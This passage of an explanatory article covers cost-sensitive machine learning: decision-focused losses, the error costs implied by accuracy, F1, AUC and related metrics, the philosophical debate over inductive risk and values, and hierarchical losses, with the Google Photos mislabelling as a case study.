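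The guarantee covers only the losses and rules in the chosen families, and the competing rules may be poor. Finocchiaro and colleagues also point out that omniprediction results often assume very rich models, which may be impractical on small devices or in advertising auctions that need an answer almost immediately. They argue that training for a known cost matrix can still be worthwhile in those settings.

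### Training on the cost of the final decision

Many decisions have more than two options. For example, a delivery company predicts the travel time on every road and then runs a program that finds the quickest route. Standard practice is to train the model to predict the times accurately, with a loss that does not depend on the route-finding problem. Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas criticised this practice in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2017). Their alternative is an example of decision-focused learning, which trains a model on the cost of the decisions its predictions lead to.

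Elmachtoub and Grigas proposed the SPO loss, named after the paper's title. If c is the list of true costs, ĉ the predicted costs and w*(ĉ) the decision that would be best if the predictions were right, then

SPO loss = cost of w*(ĉ) under c − cost of w*(c) under c.

Suppose route A takes 30 minutes and route B takes 35. A model that predicts 50 and 60 minutes has large errors, but the company still chooses A, so the SPO loss is zero. A model that predicts 33 and 32 minutes is much more accurate, but it leads the company to choose B and lose five minutes. Squared error would rank the second model higher, even though the first leads to the better decision.

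The SPO loss is hard to minimise for the same reason as the 0-1 loss. Most small changes in the predicted times leave the route unchanged, but some switch it abruptly. According to *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (2019), minimising the loss directly may be intractable even for linear models, so researchers usually train on smoother substitutes. Many of these methods solve the route-finding problem repeatedly during training. In *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression*, Schutte, Berden and colleagues (2026) identify this as a common obstacle and propose a form of regression that takes the costs into account.

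*Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to decide which data to collect. Doubling every predicted travel time, for example, leaves the best route unchanged, so the method ignores uncertainty about the overall scale of the predictions and looks for cases where candidate models predict different relative costs. In experiments on diagnosing heart disease and assigning tasks to language models, it reached the same quality of decisions with substantially less data than methods based only on prediction error.

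Wan and colleagues describe the theoretical benefit of decision-focused learning as difficult to establish. They prove that their own method can stop collecting data earlier, but the proof assumes a clear gap in decision cost between the best models and the rest. Several of the studies they cite examine the benefit for misspecified models, which cannot fully represent the true relationship in the data. As with class weights, the strongest argument for training on the decision's cost applies to these models.

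### When each design makes sense

Building costs into training makes the most sense when the model has to stay simple and its users agree on costs that are unlikely to change soon. A bank that needs a short scorecard for its loan officers might be in this position. Decision-focused training can also suit a complex planning problem if there is enough computing power to solve the problem many times during training.

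Applying costs afterwards is usually the better starting point for a flexible model with plenty of data, especially if the costs are uncertain or differ between users. This approach depends on accurate probabilities near the decision thresholds. In Probabl's card-fraud example, using a single threshold of 19% earned €236,756. That threshold was the average of those Elkan's formula gave for individual payments. Recalibrating the model raised earnings to €238,328 with the same threshold, although the gain is based on few frauds.

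Where neither case is clear, engineers can train a model each way and compare the total cost of the models' decisions on fresh data. The comparison is fair only if the ordinary model uses the threshold from the cost matrix and the weighted model uses 50%. The test data must also contain enough positive cases, because at a cost ratio of 99:1, one more missed patient can outweigh 98 fewer false alarms.

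## What do accuracy, F1 and AUC assume about the cost of errors?

Few of the metrics engineers use to choose between models let them specify the costs of errors. Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* that these metrics still imply such costs, and that switching metrics often changes which model is chosen.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 200 of them ill, and must choose between two calibrated models. Model A identifies a small group at high risk, while model B identifies a large group at very low risk.

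| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk group | 200 people, 140 ill (70%) | 500 people, 190 ill (38%) |
| Lower-risk group | 800 people, 60 ill (7.5%) | 500 people, 10 ill (2%) |
| Accuracy at a 50% threshold | 88% | 80% |
| Best balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Best F1 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Model A scores better on all four metrics. But if the hospital flags the higher-risk group, model B misses 50 fewer ill people than model A and raises 250 more false alarms. Model B is the better choice if a missed case is between 5 and 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Above 49, the hospital should flag everyone, whichever model it uses.

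### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, as do tests that grade a language model's answers only as right or wrong. Equal weights correspond to a threshold of 50%, at which model B flags nobody.

Balanced accuracy and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, another common measure, imply the same cost ratio as balanced class weights, which is (1 − b)/b for a base rate of b. Here that is 4 to 1, just below the ratio at which model B starts to have the lower total cost. In *Measuring classifier performance*, Hand (2009) considers both this ratio and equal costs almost certainly inappropriate, because people adopt them for convenience without considering how serious the errors are.

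F1 combines precision, the share of flagged people who are ill, with recall, the share of ill people the model flags. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), it equals

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 is twice the number of ill people flagged, divided by the number of ill people plus the number of people flagged. Flagging one more person with a risk of p adds 2p to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1. The best risk threshold is therefore half the best achievable F1.

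For model A this threshold is 35%, which implies that a missed case is 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm. For model B it is 27%, which implies a ratio of 2.7 to 1. The implied harm of a missed case grows as the model gets worse, even though the actual harm to patients is the same. Because F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold cannot exceed 50%, so a false alarm can never count as worse than a missed case. This makes F1 a poor fit for a spam filter, where losing a real email is usually worse than letting some spam through.

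### Does AUC use the same costs for every model?

A ROC curve plots the share of ill people a model flags against the share of healthy people it flags, as the threshold falls from 100% to 0%. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Researchers can calculate AUC without choosing a threshold or a cost, so everyone with the same data gets the same answer. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, estimated that more than 6,000 papers a year used AUC to evaluate classifiers.

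Hand's objection starts from a decision with known costs. Let a false alarm cost c and a missed case 1 − c, as in the mixture of thresholds behind proper losses. The average cost per patient is

L(c) = c(1 − b) × share of healthy people flagged + (1 − c)b × share of ill people missed.

If the model is calibrated, the cheapest threshold is c. Someone who doesn't know c could average L(c) over its plausible values, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Hand showed that if these weights follow the distribution of the model's own predictions, then

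average cost = 2b(1 − b)(1 − AUC).

Ranking models by AUC is therefore equivalent to ranking them by average cost, but with different weights for each model. Model A gives 80% of patients a risk of 7.5%, so 80% of its weight goes to costs where a missed case is about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. The other 20% goes to costs where a false alarm is more than twice as bad as a missed case. Model B's weight is split evenly between costs where a missed case is 49 times as bad as a false alarm and costs where it is 1.6 times as bad. Hand calls this incoherent, because the harm of a missed illness cannot depend on which model the hospital uses.

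Hand's alternative, the H measure, applies the same weights to every model. By default they are proportional to c(1 − c), so they are largest when the two errors are equally bad. H runs from 0 for a model that cannot separate the classes to 1 for a perfect one. Hand compared two models of bank customers and found that AUC and H ranked them in opposite orders. The first had an AUC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038, and the second had an AUC of 0.591 and an H of 0.035. Both models were barely better than guessing and the differences were small, so this example proves that the measures can disagree but is little evidence of how often the disagreement matters.

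Consistent weights can still be wrong for a particular problem. With Hand's default, model A scores 0.41 and model B 0.16, but these scores don't help a hospital with a cost ratio of 10 to 1. In 2014, Hand and Christoforos Anagnostopoulos proposed a different default for H, whose weights peak where c equals the base rate. That is the cost ratio behind balanced accuracy, which Hand had criticised in 2009. They chose it because people usually regard errors on the rarer class, such as fraudulent payments, as more serious. They still advise researchers to choose weights for each problem if they can.

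Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that Hand's result depends on users always choosing the best threshold for their costs. They consider this too optimistic, since users may not know how to find it, and the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next. Their own calculation treats every cost ratio as equally likely and, separately, uses the score of a randomly chosen patient as the threshold. When the two classes carry equal weight, the expected loss is

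(1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4.

This relationship is the same for every model, which makes AUC coherent. Even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4, because some of the random thresholds are bad. Flach and colleagues also show that this loss is the average shortfall in balanced accuracy across thresholds between adjacent patients in the ranking.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, accept the mathematics but dispute the assumption that the threshold is set by choosing a patient at random. Under that assumption, a clinic is as likely to flag nearly everyone as almost no one. No clinic would consider flagging 90% of the population for a disease that affects one person in two million. Hand and Anagnostopoulos also find it odd to average over thresholds chosen without regard to costs, when a single well-chosen threshold would do better.

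The dispute is therefore mostly about how people will use the model. Hand's objection is strong for a hospital that sets its threshold based on the costs of its errors, but weaker for a fraud team that can investigate only a fixed share of payments, because the team's threshold has to differ between models. Hand and Anagnostopoulos acknowledged in 2013 that AUC is coherent in that situation, although it treats every possible share as equally likely. A team that knows roughly how many payments it can check would do better to compare the models at that number.

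### Which patients does the precision-recall area favour?

Many researchers replace AUC with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) when positive cases are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that recommended AUPRC for this reason. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that had not made the claim.

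The two areas differ in how they count false alarms. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen ill person, and let F(t) be the share of healthy people who score above t. Then

AUC = 1 − average of F(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − b) × average of [F(t) / share of all people who score above t].

The extra division gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking. A given rate of false alarms counts ten times as much at a threshold that flags 5% of people as at one that flags 50%. Swapping an ill person with the healthy person ranked just above them raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but it raises AUPRC more when the pair is near the top.

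Optimising AUPRC can favour some groups of patients over others. People from a group with a high base rate tend to have higher scores, so improvements for that group raise AUPRC more. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly made whichever correction most improved the metric. Optimising AUC improved the ranking about equally in both groups, while most of the improvement from optimising AUPRC went to the 5% group. In a more realistic version, which made small random changes to all the scores and kept the best result, optimising AUPRC made the ranking for the 1% group worse.

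The effect was mild on real data. The team trained models on four datasets often used in fairness research and compared groups by sex and by race. Results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, but AUPRC favoured the higher-rate group more as the gap in base rates widened. The groups' base rates differed by much less than the factor of five in the simulation.

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when a drug company chooses a few molecules for costly tests. They recommend AUC when costs are unknown or missed cases are especially serious. AUC is probably the better of the two for screening, but ranking models by AUC can still lead to the wrong choice. In the hospital example, model A has the higher AUC, although model B has the lower total cost at a cost ratio of 10 to 1.

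### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit has an explicit setting for costs. For n patients and a decision threshold of t, it is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

The factor t/(1 − t) is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of finding a case. At a threshold t of 10%, each false alarm cancels one-ninth of a true positive. Researchers use decision curves, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed in 2006, to compare a model's net benefit at each threshold with that of treating everyone and that of treating nobody, which is always zero.

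| Threshold | Missed case : false alarm | Model A | Model B | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19:1 | 0.158 | 0.174 | 0.158 |
| 10% | 9:1 | 0.133 | 0.156 | 0.111 |
| 20% | 4:1 | 0.125 | 0.113 | 0.000 |
| 30% | 2.3:1 | 0.114 | 0.057 | −0.143 |
| 50% | 1:1 | 0.080 | 0.000 | −0.600 |

The better model changes from B to A as the threshold rises past 16.7%, or a cost ratio of 5 to 1. At 10%, model B's advantage is equivalent to finding about 22 more cases per 1,000 patients with no additional false alarms. At 5%, model A is no better than flagging everyone, because even its lower-risk group is above the threshold.

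Unlike AUC, net benefit falls when poor calibration leads to bad decisions, as it did with the rebalanced models for ovarian tumours. But when two models' decision curves cross, which model is better depends on the threshold, so someone still has to decide which thresholds are reasonable.

### Making costs and base rates explicit

Lombardo and colleagues propose a weighted accuracy for users who want a single number. If w is the cost of a missed case divided by the sum of the two error costs, then

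weighted accuracy = [w × TP + (1 − w) × TN] / [w × ill people + (1 − w) × healthy people],

where TN is the number of true negatives. When costs are the same for every case of a given class, the model with the highest weighted accuracy is also the one with the lowest total cost. At a ratio of 9 to 1, model A scores 77% and model B 85%. The measure also tracked total cost well in almost all of the team's tests with costs that varied from case to case.

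A hospital may know its costs but not how common the illness will be among future patients. Flores, Smith and colleagues therefore fix the cost ratio and average a version of net benefit over a range of base rates, with limits that medical experts might set. They spread the weight evenly over the logarithm of the odds, so the midpoint of a range from one in 10,000 to one in 100 is about one in 1,000. The result is a form of log loss that ignores differences between predictions outside the range that could affect a decision. Ordinary log loss corresponds to averaging over all possible base rates, which they consider too broad to be useful in a clinic.

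They tried this approach on predictions of which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for white patients. But the predictions were badly calibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients, and AUC does not measure calibration. At equal base rates, accuracy was consistently lower for African American patients. The team warns that the sample is too small to generalise from, since only about a tenth of the patients were African American and about a tenth of all patients died.

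A cost ratio still treats all missed cases as equally bad. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) gives each case its own cost, even where no financial figure exists. In one test, a model predicted from age, sex, ethnicity and body mass index whether people's systolic blood pressure was above 130. The cost of an error was how far the person's real blood pressure was from 130. The model was wrong about 21.7% of people but incurred only 14.8% of the maximum possible cost, because many of its errors involved people whose blood pressure was close to 130. Measuring harm by that distance is a judgement, and a doctor might think the danger rises faster at very high blood pressures. Using these costs in training as well as evaluation brought inconsistent benefits across the paper's datasets.

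## Can engineers avoid value judgments by reporting only probabilities?

Engineers who report calibrated probabilities and let each user set a threshold seem to avoid deciding which errors matter. Since the 1950s, philosophers of science have debated a similar question, whether scientists can manage the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis without judging how bad each mistake would be. They call this inductive risk, a term Carl Hempel introduced in 1965.

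### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the best-known version of the argument:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, in an ethical sense, a mistake would be.
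4. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their work.

Rudner supports the third step with examples. People want to be very sure before they accept that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but they need less evidence to accept that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project scientists wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever considered the question in that form.

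Rudner argued that scientific reasoning involves value judgments. Many people already agreed that values influence which problems scientists study, but defenders of value-free science could reply that those choices come before the science. Rudner's point also applies to the reasoning that follows. In statistics, for example, researchers have to choose a significance level, and he quotes a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual ones. He thought scientists who made such choices without noticing were leaving part of their method uncontrolled.

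### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first step. Suppose tests on a sample of polio vaccine give the probability that the whole batch is free of live virus. A doctor wants to vaccinate a child, and a vet a pet monkey. The vet can reasonably accept a higher risk, so no single verdict on the batch suits both. Using the strictest standard would be wrong for all the less demanding uses. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should either give both people the probability or make a separate decision for each use.

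Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost gives the same result. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that the batch contains live virus. If giving a contaminated batch to children is 1,000 times as bad as discarding a good one, the doctor's threshold is about 0.1%, so the doctor should reject the batch. If giving it to monkeys is only 50 times as bad as discarding a good one, the vet's threshold is about 2%, so the vet should use the batch. The same argument supports providing calibrated predictions and letting users set the threshold.

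Jeffrey did not consider his view fully satisfactory. It requires a theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and it does not resemble ordinary science. He noted that books on electrodynamics present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities. Prediction models fit his view better than textbooks do, because many already output probabilities, and engineers can test their calibration.

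### Is a probability also a hypothesis?

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's argument one of the strongest objections to his view.

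A hospital faces the same problem when it checks a model's calibration. Suppose the model gives 1,000 patients a 1% risk, and 10 of them turn out to be ill. The conventional 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%. That is precise enough for a clinic with a threshold of 10%, but a clinic with a threshold of 1% might want to see thousands more patients. Rudner was right that the amount of testing a probability needs depends on how people will use it. Engineers can still follow Jeffrey by publishing the interval and letting each clinic decide whether it is narrow enough.

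Isaac Levi defended value-free science differently, by separating decisions about what to believe from decisions about how to act and holding that only the second kind require value judgments. In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, Henschen argues that Rudner's supporters have refuted neither Levi nor Jeffrey. Levi's distinction may allow a researcher who wants to know whether a gene is linked to a disease to avoid value judgments. It helps the engineers behind a screening system less, because flagging a patient is an action.

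### Judgments before the final result

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) argues that scientists also risk errors earlier in their research, when they choose methods, classify data and adopt background assumptions. People who use the final result usually can't weigh these risks because they never hear about them.

One of her examples is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists gave rats dioxin for two years. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of female rats' livers at least three times, with different results. In 1990, a panel of seven could not readily agree, so they voted and counted four votes as a consensus. A pathologist who classifies borderline growths as harmless may make dioxin look too safe, while one who classifies them as cancerous may impose unnecessary costs on industry. The 1990 review led Maine to relax its regulations.

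Hiding the doses from the pathologists could have spread their errors evenly across the groups. But the two highest doses also caused visible liver damage, so the pathologists could recognise slides from those groups. Douglas thinks values should influence which error to risk when the evidence leaves the answer uncertain. She does not think values should count as evidence, or that pathologists should see what they want to see.

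### Testing Jeffrey's reply on a classifier

Labelling training data is much like classifying Douglas's slides. Suppose 10 out of 100 similar slides are clearly malignant and 20 are borderline. If the labels count borderline slides as malignant, a model trained on them should give each slide a 30% risk. If they count borderline slides as benign, it should give each a 10% risk. Both models are calibrated to their own labels, but a user with a 20% threshold would flag every slide with the first model and none with the second. Choosing between these labelling rules is a value judgment, and users can't correct for it if they don't know which rule the developers applied. Developers could instead report a 10% chance of "malignant" and a 20% chance of "borderline", although someone would still have to define "borderline".

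Jeffrey's vaccine example has a single probability, but models with different features (the facts used about each case) can give the same person different calibrated probabilities. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, recounts an example from Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* in which regulators approved a sleeping drug after trials that ignored metabolic differences between men and women, so women took doses that were too high. Suppose a dose harms 15% of women and 5% of men, and equal numbers of each take it. A model without sex as a feature would report a 10% risk for everyone. It would be calibrated overall, but a doctor who wanted to avoid risks above 12% would prescribe the dose to women. Engineers can leave out a feature on technical grounds if it does not improve predictions, but leaving one out to save money or protect privacy is a value judgment, because it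 gives up some accuracy for another benefit.

The loss function also affects which users an imperfect model serves well, and users can't recover the lost accuracy by moving their thresholds. But engineers may choose a loss for convenience. In Sterkenburg's example, a 1989 neural network for reading handwritten postcodes, Yann LeCun and colleagues used squared error because their training method could not directly minimise the number of misread digits. Sterkenburg calls this choice "epistemically unforced", meaning that no evidence singled out one loss as the best, and he leaves open whether mere convenience counts as a value. Engineers could train a model with each of several losses and compare the decisions at plausible thresholds. The choice of loss is merely technical if the decisions are nearly the same, but otherwise it favours some users over others.

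When to stop training is usually a technical decision. Engineers often stop when the loss on held-out examples no longer falls, because further training would mostly fit the model to accidental features of its training data. Any value judgment is then already in the loss. Deep networks trained with class weights are an exception. Byrd and Lipton found that class weights lose influence as training continues, so stopping earlier or later can change the balance between false alarms and missed cases.

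Jeffrey's reply does not help users who see only a yes or no, because someone else has already chosen the threshold. Developers can often avoid this value judgment by showing the probability, but that is not always practical, since few people would want to choose a threshold for each email that might be spam. Scientists who advise governments face a similar problem. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends a version of Rudner's conclusion based partly on the form in which advisers have to communicate their results. If a system reports only "low", "medium" or "high" risk, for instance, someone has to decide where each category begins.

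### Credit decisions and recidivism

In *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, Karaca (2021) argues that engineers make value judgments both when building a classifier and when deciding whether to use it. His example is a bank's model that adds up weighted facts about each applicant and approves anyone whose total is above a cut-off. The model produces no probabilities, so the engineers have to build the error costs into training. A bank that values financial security assigns a higher cost to approving a bad customer, while one that values risk-taking assigns a higher cost to refusing a good one. The same training data can therefore produce different models, and the data cannot determine which cost ratio is right.

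Jeffrey's division of labour fails for a model like this. But the bank could often do about as well by using a flexible model and applying the costs to its probabilities afterwards, and then the engineers would not need to know the cost ratio.

Karaca partly agrees with Jeffrey. He thinks that measuring how well a model's predictions match the test labels involves no social values, and that Douglas's account overstates how far values reach. This is convincing for counting errors. But he also treats the choice of a suitable metric as purely epistemic (concerned only with knowledge and evidence), and he recommends F1 when one class is rare. F1 implies its own cost ratio, so recommending it is not neutral about how much each kind of error matters.

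In a 2022 paper, Justin Biddle studied systems that predict recidivism, or whether offenders will commit further crimes. As Sterkenburg summarises it, Biddle found value judgments at six stages: framing the problem, choosing data, balancing accuracy against explainability, defining fairness, choosing the form of the output, and deciding how much to disclose. Biddle focused on COMPAS, a system used in American courts. Critics objected that its rates of false positives and false negatives differed between groups. Later work showed that people with the same score reoffended at the same rate in each group. Except in trivial cases, no system can meet both standards of fairness.

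The invented figures below show how this conflict affects calibrated probabilities. Each group has 100 people, and the system flags anyone with a risk above 50%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Given a 60% risk | 50 people, 30 reoffend | 20 people, 12 reoffend |
| Given a 20% risk | 50 people, 10 reoffend | 80 people, 16 reoffend |
| False positives among those who do not reoffend | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |
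| False negatives among those who reoffend | 10 of 40 (25%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |

A 60% risk means the same in both groups, but people who would not reoffend are three times as likely to be flagged in group 1 as in group 2. A court that received the probabilities could use different thresholds to narrow such gaps, although it would then treat people with the same predicted risk differently. If the developers report only who is flagged, they decide for the court whether to make this tradeoff.

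### Does the argument prove too much?

Some writers draw much broader conclusions about values in machine learning. Sterkenburg quotes a 2023 deep learning textbook that says models are "deeply value-laden" because they generalise from limited data.

Sterkenburg thinks some of the arguments for such conclusions are too quick. Following the philosopher Zina Ward, he argues that a choice isn't value-laden merely because people's values led them to start the project or because its errors can affect others, since every choice in a deployed system would then qualify. He therefore looks at the reasons for each choice. LeCun's team designed their network to detect the same small patterns across the whole image, because a pattern that helps identify a digit in one place is likely to help elsewhere. This is a reason to expect accurate predictions, regardless of how much a misdelivered letter matters.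 Sterkenburg still thinks practical choices inevitably enter the design of real algorithms, and he does not try to refute the argument from inductive risk.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, try to refute the argument from inductive risk. They argue that inductive risk adds nothing to the point that scientists can be wrong, which defenders of value-free science already accept. They also argue that scientists rarely accept a theory based on one significance test and can resolve many disagreements by gathering other kinds of evidence. They think that using social values to set the standard of evidence would encourage wishful thinking and make agreement harder.

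Their objection is strongest for questions that researchers can leave open while they gather evidence, such as whether a chemical causes cancer, but a clinic has to decide what to do about a patient now. Uygun Tunç and Tunç distinguish scientific judgments from practical decisions, and a clinic's threshold is a practical decision. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) respond to a similar critic, Brian MacGillivray, who rejects the argument as applied to risk assessment. They accept that his criticisms work against some versions of the argument, but maintain that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

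Another difficulty is that people often follow conventions or rely on opaque algorithms without making any ethical judgment of their own. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, accepts that these cases are counterexamples if the argument is about personal values, but suggests that the values may belong to institutions or to people in the past. This could explain a medical cut-off that an expert panel chose years ago after weighing the harms, but it is less helpful for an inherited default such as the 50% threshold, which may reflect nobody's values.

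## What happens when a classifier treats every confusion as equally bad?

A classifier that sorts photos into 1,000 categories can confuse them in 999,000 ways, and standard training treats all these mistakes alike because cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the right label. Suppose a photo shows a Norfolk terrier and the model gives that breed a 60% chance. The loss is 0.51 whether the other 40% goes to the Norwich terrier, which looks almost identical, or to "person". Wu, Tygert and LeCun (2017), in *A hierarchical loss and its problems when classifying non-hierarchically*, argue that confusing a sheepdog with a skyscraper should be penalized more than confusing it with a poodle, but that common losses seldom reflect this.

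A flat loss treats every wrong answer as equally bad. Engineers can still apply a cost matrix to the model's probabilities, but most image classifiers output the most probable label, which is the best choice only if all mistakes are equally bad.

The usual scores for image classifiers also count every mistake equally. The organisers of the contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, at first also measured how far each wrong answer was from the truth, but they dropped this measure because it ranked the entries in the same order as simpler measures. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) later compared well-known networks on ImageNet. Newer networks made far fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes were about as severe as before.

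### Google Photos in 2015

In June 2015, software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported that gorillas and some other primates were still missing from the app's labels more than two years later.

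The New York Times repeated the check in 2023 with 44 images (PetaPixel, *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas*, 2023). Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but returned nothing for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although some of the images showed primates. The New York Times reported the same gap in Apple's app (*Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s*, 2023). Selier (2024) announced a major upgrade to Google's photo search in *Ask Photos*, so these checks do not show how the current version behaves.

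Removing a label prevents one insulting error but does not make a system better at recognising people. PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025) describes how Apple's app confused the writer's late grandmother, a Black woman born in Ghana, with his wife's dog. A single case cannot show how common such errors are or what causes them.

### Was the loss function to blame?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggests that the classifier in the Google case probably used a uniform loss, under which labelling a person as a gorilla is no worse than confusing two breeds of terrier. This is plausible, because uniform losses were standard in 2015, but Google never published a technical account of the cause.

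A more common explanation is that the training data contained too few Black people. Yonatan Zunger, then the chief architect of Google's social products, later wrote that the data included people of all races, but that photographers' standards for a good image favour white faces. He said the system had also labelled white people as dogs and seals. He did not say how often either mistake happened, so his account does not show whether Black people were at greater risk. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* quotes a statement about a later case, in which Google said that even an accurate model may learn or amplify biases in its data.

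Better testing might have caught the error whatever its cause, but testers who looked only at overall accuracy could easily have missed it. If a system labels people as gorillas in ten of 100,000 test photos, correcting all ten raises accuracy by just 0.01 percentage points. To notice the error, testers would have had to examine individual mistakes or test photos of dark-skinned people separately.

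The mistake was so hurtful because racists have long compared Black people to apes. Nothing in a collection of labelled photos indicates that "gorilla" is a worse label for a person than "seal", but engineers who know this history can give that error a larger penalty in a cost matrix.

Suppose a network assigns a badly lit photo of a person an 85% probability of showing a gorilla, 10% a person and 5% a dog. If every mistake costs one unit, the label "gorilla" has the lowest expected cost, at 0.15. The table instead uses invented costs that reflect the harm of each mistake, and adds the option of leaving the photo unlabelled.

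| Label | If person | If gorilla | If dog | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Gorilla | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 100.05 |
| Dog | 100 | 1 | 0 | 10.85 |
| No label | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

With these costs, the app should leave the photo unlabelled. It would still label a photo "gorilla" if the chance that it showed a person were below about 0.05% and a dog were also unlikely, so many zoo photos could keep their labels. Removing the label has the same effect as setting the costs in the "gorilla" row so high that the system never chooses it. Google's fix gave up every correct use of the label to avoid repeating the insult. That may have been reasonable, since few users need to search for gorillas.

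A cost matrix might not have prevented the original mistake. If the network had assigned a 99.99% probability to "gorilla" for Alciné's photos, even a cost of 1,000 would not have changed the label. A threshold of 0.05% also requires extremely accurate probabilities, which engineers could check only with thousands of photos of people, including many with dark skin. A matrix would have made the app avoid the gorilla label in uncertain cases, but recognising people more reliably would have required better data. To set the cost, someone at Google would also have had to think of this confusion before the launch.

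### Costs from a tree of categories

Filling in 999,000 costs by hand is impractical, so researchers usually derive them from an existing classification. WordNet, a database of English words, arranges its nouns in a hierarchy, with terriers under dogs and dogs under animals. The cost of a mistake is the height in the hierarchy of the smallest group that contains both the predicted and the true label. Confusing two terrier breeds therefore has a much lower cost than confusing a terrier with a teapot.

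Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010), in *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, tested these costs on 10,184 categories. For each image, they estimated the probability of every label and chose the label with the lowest expected cost. This lowered the average cost for all four classification methods they tried. In one example, a classifier that ignored the hierarchy labelled a pug "mohair", at a cost of 16, while the version that used it answered "puppy", at a cost of 5. For a whipsnake, the label changed from "sundial", at a cost of 16, to "ribbon snake", at a cost of 3. The new answers are still wrong, but they are much more useful to someone searching for photos of dogs or snakes. The best method was right only 6.4% of the time on this task, so there were many errors that could be made less severe.

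Bertinetto and colleagues instead built the hierarchy into training. The first of their two losses splits the probability of a label into steps down the tree. The probability of a Norfolk terrier, for instance, is the probability of a dog multiplied by the probability of that breed given a dog. The loss is then

− Σ λ × ln P(group | the larger group above it),

where the sum runs over the steps and the weight λ shrinks further down the tree. If every λ is 1, this is ordinary cross-entropy. If each step counts 61% as much as the one above it, and the tree has only these two steps, the terrier photo has a loss of 0.31 when the other 40% goes to the Norwich terrier and 0.51 when it goes to "person".

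Their second loss, soft labels, trains the network to assign some probability to labels related to the right one, instead of 100% to the right label. A label at distance d from the right one, measured as a fraction of the tree's height, gets a share proportional to exp(−βd), so a smaller β spreads the probability more widely. In a tree 13 levels high, the closest relatives of the right label each get 68% as much probability as the right label when β is 5, but 10% when β is 30.

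The table shows their results on 608 ImageNet categories. Severity is the height of the smallest group containing both the true and predicted labels, and a correct answer has a severity of zero.

| Training loss | Photos misclassified | Average severity per mistake | Average severity per photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| Weighted steps, mild | 32.3% | 6.87 | 2.22 |
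| Weighted steps, strong | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| Soft labels, β = 30 | 31.7% | 6.98 | 2.21 |
| Soft labels, β = 5 | 37.3% | 6.62 | 2.47 |

The strong versions made less severe mistakes on average, but so many more of them that the total severity rose. Results were slightly better on a dataset of 1,010 species, where mild versions of both losses reduced the severity per photo from 1.07 to 1.03 without increasing the number of mistakes.

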